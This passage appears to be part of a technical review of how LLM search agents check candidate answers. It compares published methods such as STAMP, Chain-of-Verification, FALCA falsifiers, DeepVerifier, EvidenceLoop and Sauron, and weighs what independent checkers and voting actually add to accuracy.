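Suppose the agent's third search finds the list of prize winners, which confirms two of the required facts, and the answer later cites that list. The search gets a credit of 0.06. Training then encourages that search 6% more than the other steps if the answer was right, and discourages it 6% less if the answer was wrong. The reward for the answer stays the same, so a bad attempt still counts as bad even if it included good searches.

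Xu and colleagues added STAMP to three kinds of reward, using the same 30-billion-parameter starting model, training questions and search tools each time. The table shows accuracy without and with STAMP on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and xbench-DS, another search test.

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 18.9% → 20.9% | 30.8% → 36.3% | 70% → 73% |
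| Required people and things found | 15.9% → 17.0% | 27.7% → 29.4% | 65% → 65% |
| Right answer and clues, as in Zhang and colleagues | 18.3% → 20.5% | 31.1% → 34.6% | 69% → 71% |

STAMP helped in eight of the nine comparisons and made no difference in the other. However, the clue reward by itself scored slightly lower on BrowseComp than the reward for the answer alone, 18.3% against 18.9%. Zhang and colleagues had found that a clue reward clearly helped the same underlying model when the training questions were different, so the benefit may depend on the training data.

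Xu and colleagues also changed parts of STAMP one at a time, using the reward for the answer only.

| Version | BrowseComp accuracy |
|---|---|
| No STAMP | 18.9% |
| Full STAMP | 20.9% |
| Matches words instead of using a model to judge support | 15.6% |
| Credits every step that meets a supporting page | 19.2% |
| Adjusts right attempts only | 20.1% |
| No limit on credit per step | 16.3% |
| Limit of 0.05 per step | 17.9% |
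| Limit of 0.15 per step | 16.3% |

Matching words did worse than leaving STAMP out, which makes sense because a page can mention a novelist and a prize without saying that the novelist won it. The results for the credit limit are harder to explain. Accuracy was 18.9% without credit, 17.9% with a limit of 0.05, 20.9% at 0.10 and 16.3% at 0.15. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs may be about as large as STAMP's two-point gain on BrowseComp. The paper gives one score for each version and compares the versions on the same tests it uses for its main results, so the chosen settings may also look better than they would on new questions.

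STAMP rewards finding support for the right answer, which is only part of checking a candidate. A search showing that the first novelist never won the prize would usually earn no credit, because the final answer would not need to cite the page it found. Xu and colleagues report only accuracy on these tests, not how many clues the agents checked.

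## Having a separate checker test the candidate

A separate model call or agent can test candidates and rule out wrong ones without continuing the reasoning that proposed them. LiveLedger only partly separates checking from proposing, because the agent that chose the candidate still decides what to do about the table.

A checker can be separate in one respect and not in another. In the novelist example, it might share any of these with the agent:

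- the context, such as notes saying that the writer fits all five clues, which the checker might simply believe
- the model, which could misread the same biography in the same way twice
- the sources, so that one wrong page misleads both
- the list of clues, so that if the agent left out the sibling, the checker would too

### How much a second check helps

If each check wrongly accepted a bad candidate 30% of the time, a bad candidate would pass both of two independent checks 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time.

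Now suppose that the second check copies the first one's mistake in half of the cases and judges independently in the rest. A bad candidate then gets through

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5%

of the time, so the copying wipes out half of the improvement.

A second check also rejects some right answers. If each check accepts a right candidate 90% of the time, both accept it only 81% of the time, assuming the two checks are independent when the candidate is right. The table applies these rates to 100 candidates, half of them right.

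| Checks | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Two, independent | 40.5 | 4.5 | 90% |
| Two, with copying | 40.5 | 9.75 | 81% |

Statisticians can express the same loss as an effective number of judges. If five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the panel is equivalent to about 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent judges. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites research showing that panels of language models make correlated errors, partly because their training left them with the same quirks. Adding models to a panel can therefore help less than adding independent judges would.

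### Checking without seeing the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own answers in four steps:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft.

In one example, the user asks for politicians born in New York and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model then generates a question about where Clinton was born, answers "Chicago" and removes her from the list. It could produce the correct birthplace but hadn't used it when writing the list.

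The researchers compared several ways of doing the third step. In the joint form, the model writes and answers the questions in a single response, with the draft in its prompt. In the two-step form, it answers them in a new prompt that contains only the questions. In the factored form, it answers each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor its other answers.

The table shows results for 56 questions asking for people with a given profession and birthplace. The model was Llama 65B.

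| Method | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Share of names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

The two-step form, which hides the draft, left fewer wrong names than the joint form and nearly as many right ones. The factored form, which also gives each question its own prompt, didn't help further on these lists. On a harder set of lists, the share of names that were right rose from 15% with the joint form to 22% with the factored form.

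Compared with no checking, the two-step check removed about three-quarters of the wrong names but also about a third of the right ones.

The model had no search tools, so it could check its draft only against its own memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that such a check can confirm a wrong answer when the model's knowledge is wrong or out of date, and adds retrieval to the method. Checkers for search agents also use outside evidence. Some search for it themselves, while others read only the pages the agent has found.

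### Agents that try to refute the candidate

Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FALCA*, pair a search agent with "falsifiers", agents that try to prove its candidates wrong. The system repeats four steps:

1. The search agent gathers evidence. From time to time, it writes compressed notes, a list of clues and a list of candidates.
2. Each candidate goes to its own falsifier, which also receives the original question, the notes and the clue list. The falsifier searches for evidence against the candidate before it looks for support.
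3. The falsifier returns "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", along with the failed or open clues and suggestions for further searches.
4. The search agent adds these reports to its notes and continues.

Under the instructions, a candidate needs direct evidence that it fits the most important clues, even if the falsifier found nothing against it. The search agent also must not answer with a rejected or uncertain candidate unless later evidence settles the objection.

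In one run, the search agent was looking for an Indian sportsperson and proposed Joseph G Abraham, who seemed to fit the clues about an award and a gold medal. The question required someone who was born before Indian independence and won the medal in a capital city. The falsifier found that Abraham was born after independence and won his medal in Guangzhou, and it suggested searching for gold medallists born before independence. The search agent did so and found the right answer, Tulsidas Balaram.

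The falsifiers are only partly independent of the search agent. They use the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and the same search tools. Each one starts with a fresh context, but that context includes the search agent's notes. A misleading summary could therefore influence a falsifier, though it can detect a missing clue by comparing the clue list with the original question.

### Separating the falsifiers from the training

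Dou and colleagues also trained the model to work this way, so the falsifiers alone do not account for the full system's gain. The table gives average scores on five search tests, including BrowseComp.

| Model | Without falsifiers | With falsifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.8 | 55.5 |
| Trained | 52.8 | 64.7 |

Falsifiers added 3.7 points to the untrained model's score and 11.9 points to the trained model's. Training without falsifiers added only 1.0 point, so most of the total gain of 12.9 points came from combining the two. A plausible reason is that the untrained model received useful reports but often failed to act on them.

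The 52.8 result may make falsifiers look more necessary than they are. The paper doesn't make clear whether that model was trained without falsifiers or only tested without them. If it had learned to rely on their reports, removing them for the test would have lowered its score more than training without them from the start.

The untrained model's gain was also uneven. More than half of it came from WideSearch, which asks agents to collect many separate facts rather than find one candidate that meets several clues. On BrowseComp, the score rose from 32.7% to 39.0% with untrained falsifiers, and training then raised it to 56.0%. On GAIA, the score fell from 65.0% to 62.1% with untrained falsifiers. That drop could be due to chance or to falsifiers rejecting correct answers, but Dou and colleagues don't report how often such rejections happened.

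Training first on copying successful runs raised the average from 55.5 to 60.5, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 64.7. Reinforcement learning helped only when it also rewarded progress during the run. With a reward for the final answer alone, the average was 60.1. To reward progress, a language model graded each step and gave credit for refuting an unsupported candidate, which STAMP would usually leave unrewarded.

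The trained system used a lot of computing, averaging about 80 turns, 64 searches and 8.7 million tokens per question. A version trained with a more standard form of reinforcement learning used 6.7 million tokens and scored 61.2, so part of the final gain may come from searching longer. The researchers say they gave the same budget to the trained versions with and without falsifiers, but they don't report how much of it the version without falsifiers used.

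### Asking what could be wrong

FALCA's instruction to look for contrary evidence first may matter because it changes what a checker looks up. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this by comparing two checkers on agents that carry out actions in software applications. ACCORD works out what has to be true for an action to be right, while BLACKSWAN lists possible errors in the action before testing for them.

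On failed tasks, BLACKSWAN looked up 0.91 new pieces of information per check, compared with 0.26 for ACCORD. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks covered the application where the fault was, compared with 11.3% of BLACKSWAN's failures.

These two checkers differ in more than one way, so the researchers also varied the question and the written list separately. Asking how an action could be wrong helped when the checker committed to a list of suspicions in advance. A search agent's checker could write "the writer may not be on the list of prize winners" before opening the list of winners, so that it can't switch to an easier clue unnoticed.

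### Targeted questions about a run

A checker that starts the whole question again may repeat the agent's mistakes. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, therefore built DeepVerifier, which asks at most three questions about the weakest parts of a run. They first collected 555 errors from failed runs and sorted them into 13 types, such as relying on the wrong source or drawing a conclusion too early. DeepVerifier then works as follows:

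1. A model summarises the run, listing the sources the agent used and what it took from each.
2. It compares the summary with the list of error types and flags suspicious steps.
3. It writes up to three questions that outside evidence could answer.
4. A second agent searches for the answers.
5. A judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection.

This resembles DRIFT, which also looks for poorly supported claims in a run, but DRIFT doesn't search for new evidence.

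Wan and colleagues tested DeepVerifier on answers to web questions from GAIA, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet both to produce and to check them. Their reported percentages correspond to 42 wrong answers and 48 right ones.

| Version | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
| Without targeted questions | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |
| Without new searches | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |

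Without new searches, the checker caught only six wrong answers. By reading the run, it could spot obvious failures but not unsupported claims that sounded plausible. With targeted questions, it caught ten more wrong answers than an agent that checked the whole answer at once, but it also rejected seven more correct answers. A quarter of DeepVerifier's rejections were of correct answers.

Three questions may also be too few when there are many clues. In the novelist example, a checker could use all three on the birthplace, the pharmacy training and the first novel, and never check the prize or the sibling. DeepVerifier avoids this only if it flags the unchecked clues as the suspicious part of the run.

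### What happens after a rejection

DeepVerifier can send a rejected answer back to the agent with advice on what to try next. The agent keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer or the agent reaches a limit. The table shows accuracy with Claude 3.7 Sonnet for up to ten rounds.

| Test | No feedback | Best round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | about 52% | 60.1% | about 59% |
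| xbench-DeepSearch | 41% | 47% | 44% |
| BrowseComp | 5% | 10% | 9% |

Accuracy peaked within four rounds on all three tests. According to Wan and colleagues, the agent corrected many wrong answers in the early rounds but few in the later ones, while the checker kept rejecting a smaller number of right answers, some of which the agent then changed to wrong ones. Further rounds therefore brought more risk than benefit.

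The best round to stop at is also easier to pick after seeing the results. On xbench-DeepSearch, accuracy was 47% after two rounds but fell back to 41% after three, so stopping after the third round would have yielded no gain.

The limit of three questions keeps the computation for each check fairly small, and the loop ends as soon as the checker accepts an answer. Wan and colleagues describe this as a better use of computing power than running the whole search several times, but they don't report how much either approach uses in total.

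### Judging each claim by its source

Some checkers test whether the pages the agent has already found support what it says, without looking for new ones. Song, Liu and colleagues built one such system, EvidenceLoop, which they first described in October 2025 (*Demystifying Deep Search*, 2026). Three agents search in parallel and save every result in a shared store, where each result has its own number. An agent that proposes an answer must break it into single claims and cite the number of the evidence for each.

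The checker then opens the stored evidence and tests whether it supports each claim, whether the claims together lead to the answer, and whether the answer fits the question. If any of these tests fails, the agent gets specific feedback and can continue searching.

The test questions contained no clues to check against a candidate. One asked who the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes is. The researchers blocked the direct route, so an agent had to go from Cornes to his brother, then to the brother's stepmother, then to her husband. The results are therefore better evidence about following clues in sequence than about checking one candidate against several clues.

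Accuracy rose from 20% to 25% with the model DeepSeek-R1, and from 20.5% to 28.5% with a later version of that model. These gains include the effects of parallel searching and the evidence store. To separate these effects, *Demystifying Deep Search* reports results for the later version with one part of the system removed at a time.

| Version | Search score | Use of evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|
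| Full EvidenceLoop | 71.5 | 25.0 |
| Without the checker | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| Without the evidence store | 63.0 | 24.4 |

The search score measures how well the system found what it needed, and the second score measures how well it turned sufficient evidence into right answers. The checker made a small difference to both. Removing the store lowered the search score more than removing the checker did. The comparison doesn't include accuracy, so it can't show how much of the 8-point gain came from the checker.

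EvidenceLoop was also no better than the model alone at declining to answer when it lacked evidence. With DeepSeek-R1, its F1 for this was 18.0, compared with 18.8 for the model alone. This is surprising because the checker's main purpose is to block unsupported answers. One possible cause is that if no answer passes the check, the system makes a last attempt to answer from whatever evidence it has.

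*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that isolates the checker more strictly. Sauron grades a finished run against a list of criteria. An investigator looks through the run and its results, proposes claims, and cites where the evidence for each one is. A separate model call then checks each claim and is given only the claim and the cited passage. For exact values, a program makes the comparison instead. Sauron accepts a verdict only if enough verified claims support it.

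Suppose the investigator claims the novelist won a prize in 1974 and cites the list of winners. The checker would see the claim and the list, but not the investigator's reasons for believing this is the right writer. If the list gives another name for 1974, nothing else in the checker's context would lead it to overlook the mismatch.

Sanayei and colleagues mainly tested Sauron on a personal assistant that did jobs such as reviewing a user's subscriptions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96 against human judgments of 2,586 criteria across 100 runs. It cost $298, while the strongest alternative reached 0.92 and cost $388. In a separate test with deliberately added faults, Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs.

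The isolated check of claims contributed only part of this accuracy. Removing it lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%, whereas preventing Sauron from reading the record of the run lowered F1 by 0.15. Access to this evidence therefore mattered more than the isolated check, at least with such a strong model.

Sauron's mistakes suggest why a careful checker rejects right answers. It disagreed with the human judges on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and in 48 of these it read the criterion more strictly than they did. It often marked a criterion as unmet because of its literal wording or one minor part. A checker for search answers could likewise reject the right novelist because a biography says "studied pharmacy" where the question says "trained as a pharmacist".

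Sauron did less well on a test closer to web research. In 117 runs on GAIA questions, it found 73% of the errors that people had marked, compared with 55% for the next best method. Over the whole test, which also included programming tasks, it cost about twice as much as the alternatives.

A check limited to cited sources can't find counter-evidence on a page that nobody has opened. It would also tend to pass an answer that rests on a false report, as in *DRNOISE*.

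### Errors that the checker and the agent share

The designs differ in what the checker takes from the agent. In the table, "model" refers to the main tests of each system.

| Design | What it sees of the agent's work | Model | Sources | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification, factored | One question at a time | Same | The model's memory | Questions based on the draft |
| FALCA | Compressed notes | Same | Its own searches | Clues in the question |
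| DeepVerifier | Summary of the run | Same | Its own searches | Up to three doubtful points |
| EvidenceLoop | Claims and stored evidence | Same | Pages the agents found | Claims behind the answer |
| Sauron | One claim at a time in the isolated check | Different | Record and results of the run | Criteria written by people |

Four of the five use the same model for both jobs. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied whether that matters, using 37 models and nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much a checker would help if a model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer:

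gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the example with 100 candidates, one check gives a gain of 75 − 50 = 25 percentage points.

Gains were largest when the checker came from a different family of models and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. This would be expected if related models fail to detect the same mistakes.

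Another explanation is that a strong model has already done much of the checking, so a further check by the same model has fewer errors left to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. The checkers in this study also couldn't look anything up. A search agent's checker can find a page that contradicts the model's assumptions, so using the same model to search and check may do less harm.

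A different model isn't always a better checker. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, found that Tongyi DeepResearch, a strong search agent, checked answers poorly, so they used another model, GLM-4.5, as the checker. The combined system ran Tongyi DeepResearch 16 times per question and reached 69% on BrowseComp, compared with 43% for a single run. The gain includes the effect of the extra runs, so it doesn't show how much changing the checker helped.

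A checker's test results also depend on which model produced the answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 checkers on answers from 15 models. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which made their wrong answers easier to reject. FALCA's small model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are much weaker than today's best agents, whose wrong candidates may be harder to catch.

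### Voting among several runs

An agent can also answer the same question several times and take the most common answer, which needs no checker. But the runs share a model and usually a search engine, so they may all settle on the same wrong candidate. For example, if three of eight runs name a well-known writer who fits three of the five clues, two name the right novelist, and the other three each name a different person, the agent will choose the well-known writer.

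Zeng and colleagues found that a vote among an agent's runs often fails to pick the correct answer even when one of the runs has found it. At least one of 16 runs by the model Kimi K2 was right for about 34% of 100 BrowseComp questions, but a vote among the 16 was right for only about 12%.

A separate checker, with the same model and search tools as the agent, then looked up whether each answer met the conditions in the question and gave the answer a confidence score. Checking took much less work than searching. GLM-4.5 needed an average of 75.3 tool calls to produce an answer and 18.0 to check one.

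| Method | GLM-4.5 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 8 runs | 35.7% | about 10% |
| Vote among 32 runs | 40.8% | 15.2% |
| 8 runs with a checker | 45% | 18% |

For GLM-4.5, the 24 additional runs took about 560 more tool calls per question, while the checker took about 100. With 100 questions, the difference between 40.8% and 45% could be due to chance, but the difference in tool calls is large. How many calls a checker saves depends on the kind of question. On xbench-DeepSearch, Zeng and colleagues judged that checking was almost as hard as solving and didn't use a checker.

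The figures below, from Zhao and colleagues, show what the checker adds in FineVerify, the system that checks every answer against every clue. With each method, GPT-5-mini had four attempts at each of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

| How the final answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 49.5% |
| Most common answer | 49.5% |
| Answer the agent was most confident about | 59.5% |
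| One overall score from a checker | 58.0% |
| Clue-by-clue check | 60.5% |

The vote didn't help. Checking each clue helped, but it was only one point better than trusting the agent's own confidence, which needs no checker. The advantage grew with more attempts, and with 16 attempts the clue-by-clue check reached 70.0%.

When at least one of the four attempts gave a right answer, the clue-by-clue check picked a right one 99.2% of the time. Most of the remaining failures were questions that no attempt had answered correctly, so a better way of choosing among the attempts could not have fixed them.

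Although the same model produced and checked the answers here, its choice was nearly always correct. But picking one answer out of four is easier than deciding whether to accept a single answer. A checker that overrates every candidate can still rank the right one first. If the agent offers only one candidate and it is wrong, the same overrating leads the checker to accept it.

### Whether independence itself helps

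No published study of search agents appears to have changed only the checker's independence, by keeping the same checker and letting it see more of the agent's reasoning. When Dou and colleagues removed the falsifiers, the system lost the falsifiers' searches and reports as well as their separate context. Wan and colleagues removed the targeted questions or the new searches, and Sanayei and colleagues removed the check of claims.

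Chain-of-Verification comes closest to isolating the effect of hiding the draft answer from the checker. Its joint and two-step forms use the same model and differ mainly in whether the model can see the draft when it answers the checking questions. But the two-step form also splits one prompt into two, which might help by itself, and the test used an older model without search.

Lu and colleagues varied how closely the checker was related to the model that wrote the answers, but models from different families also differ in skill. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how lenient each checker is and how convincing each model's wrong answers are. *Verification Mirage* (2026) accounts for both, using questions about medical images, and also hides from the checker which model wrote each answer.

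A direct test of whether search agents benefit from a separate checker would give one checker the same candidates and the same number of searches, but include the agent's notes in only half of the trials. Until someone runs that test, the gains from FALCA and DeepVerifier are better evidence for running new searches on a candidate's weak points than for keeping the checker separate from the agent.
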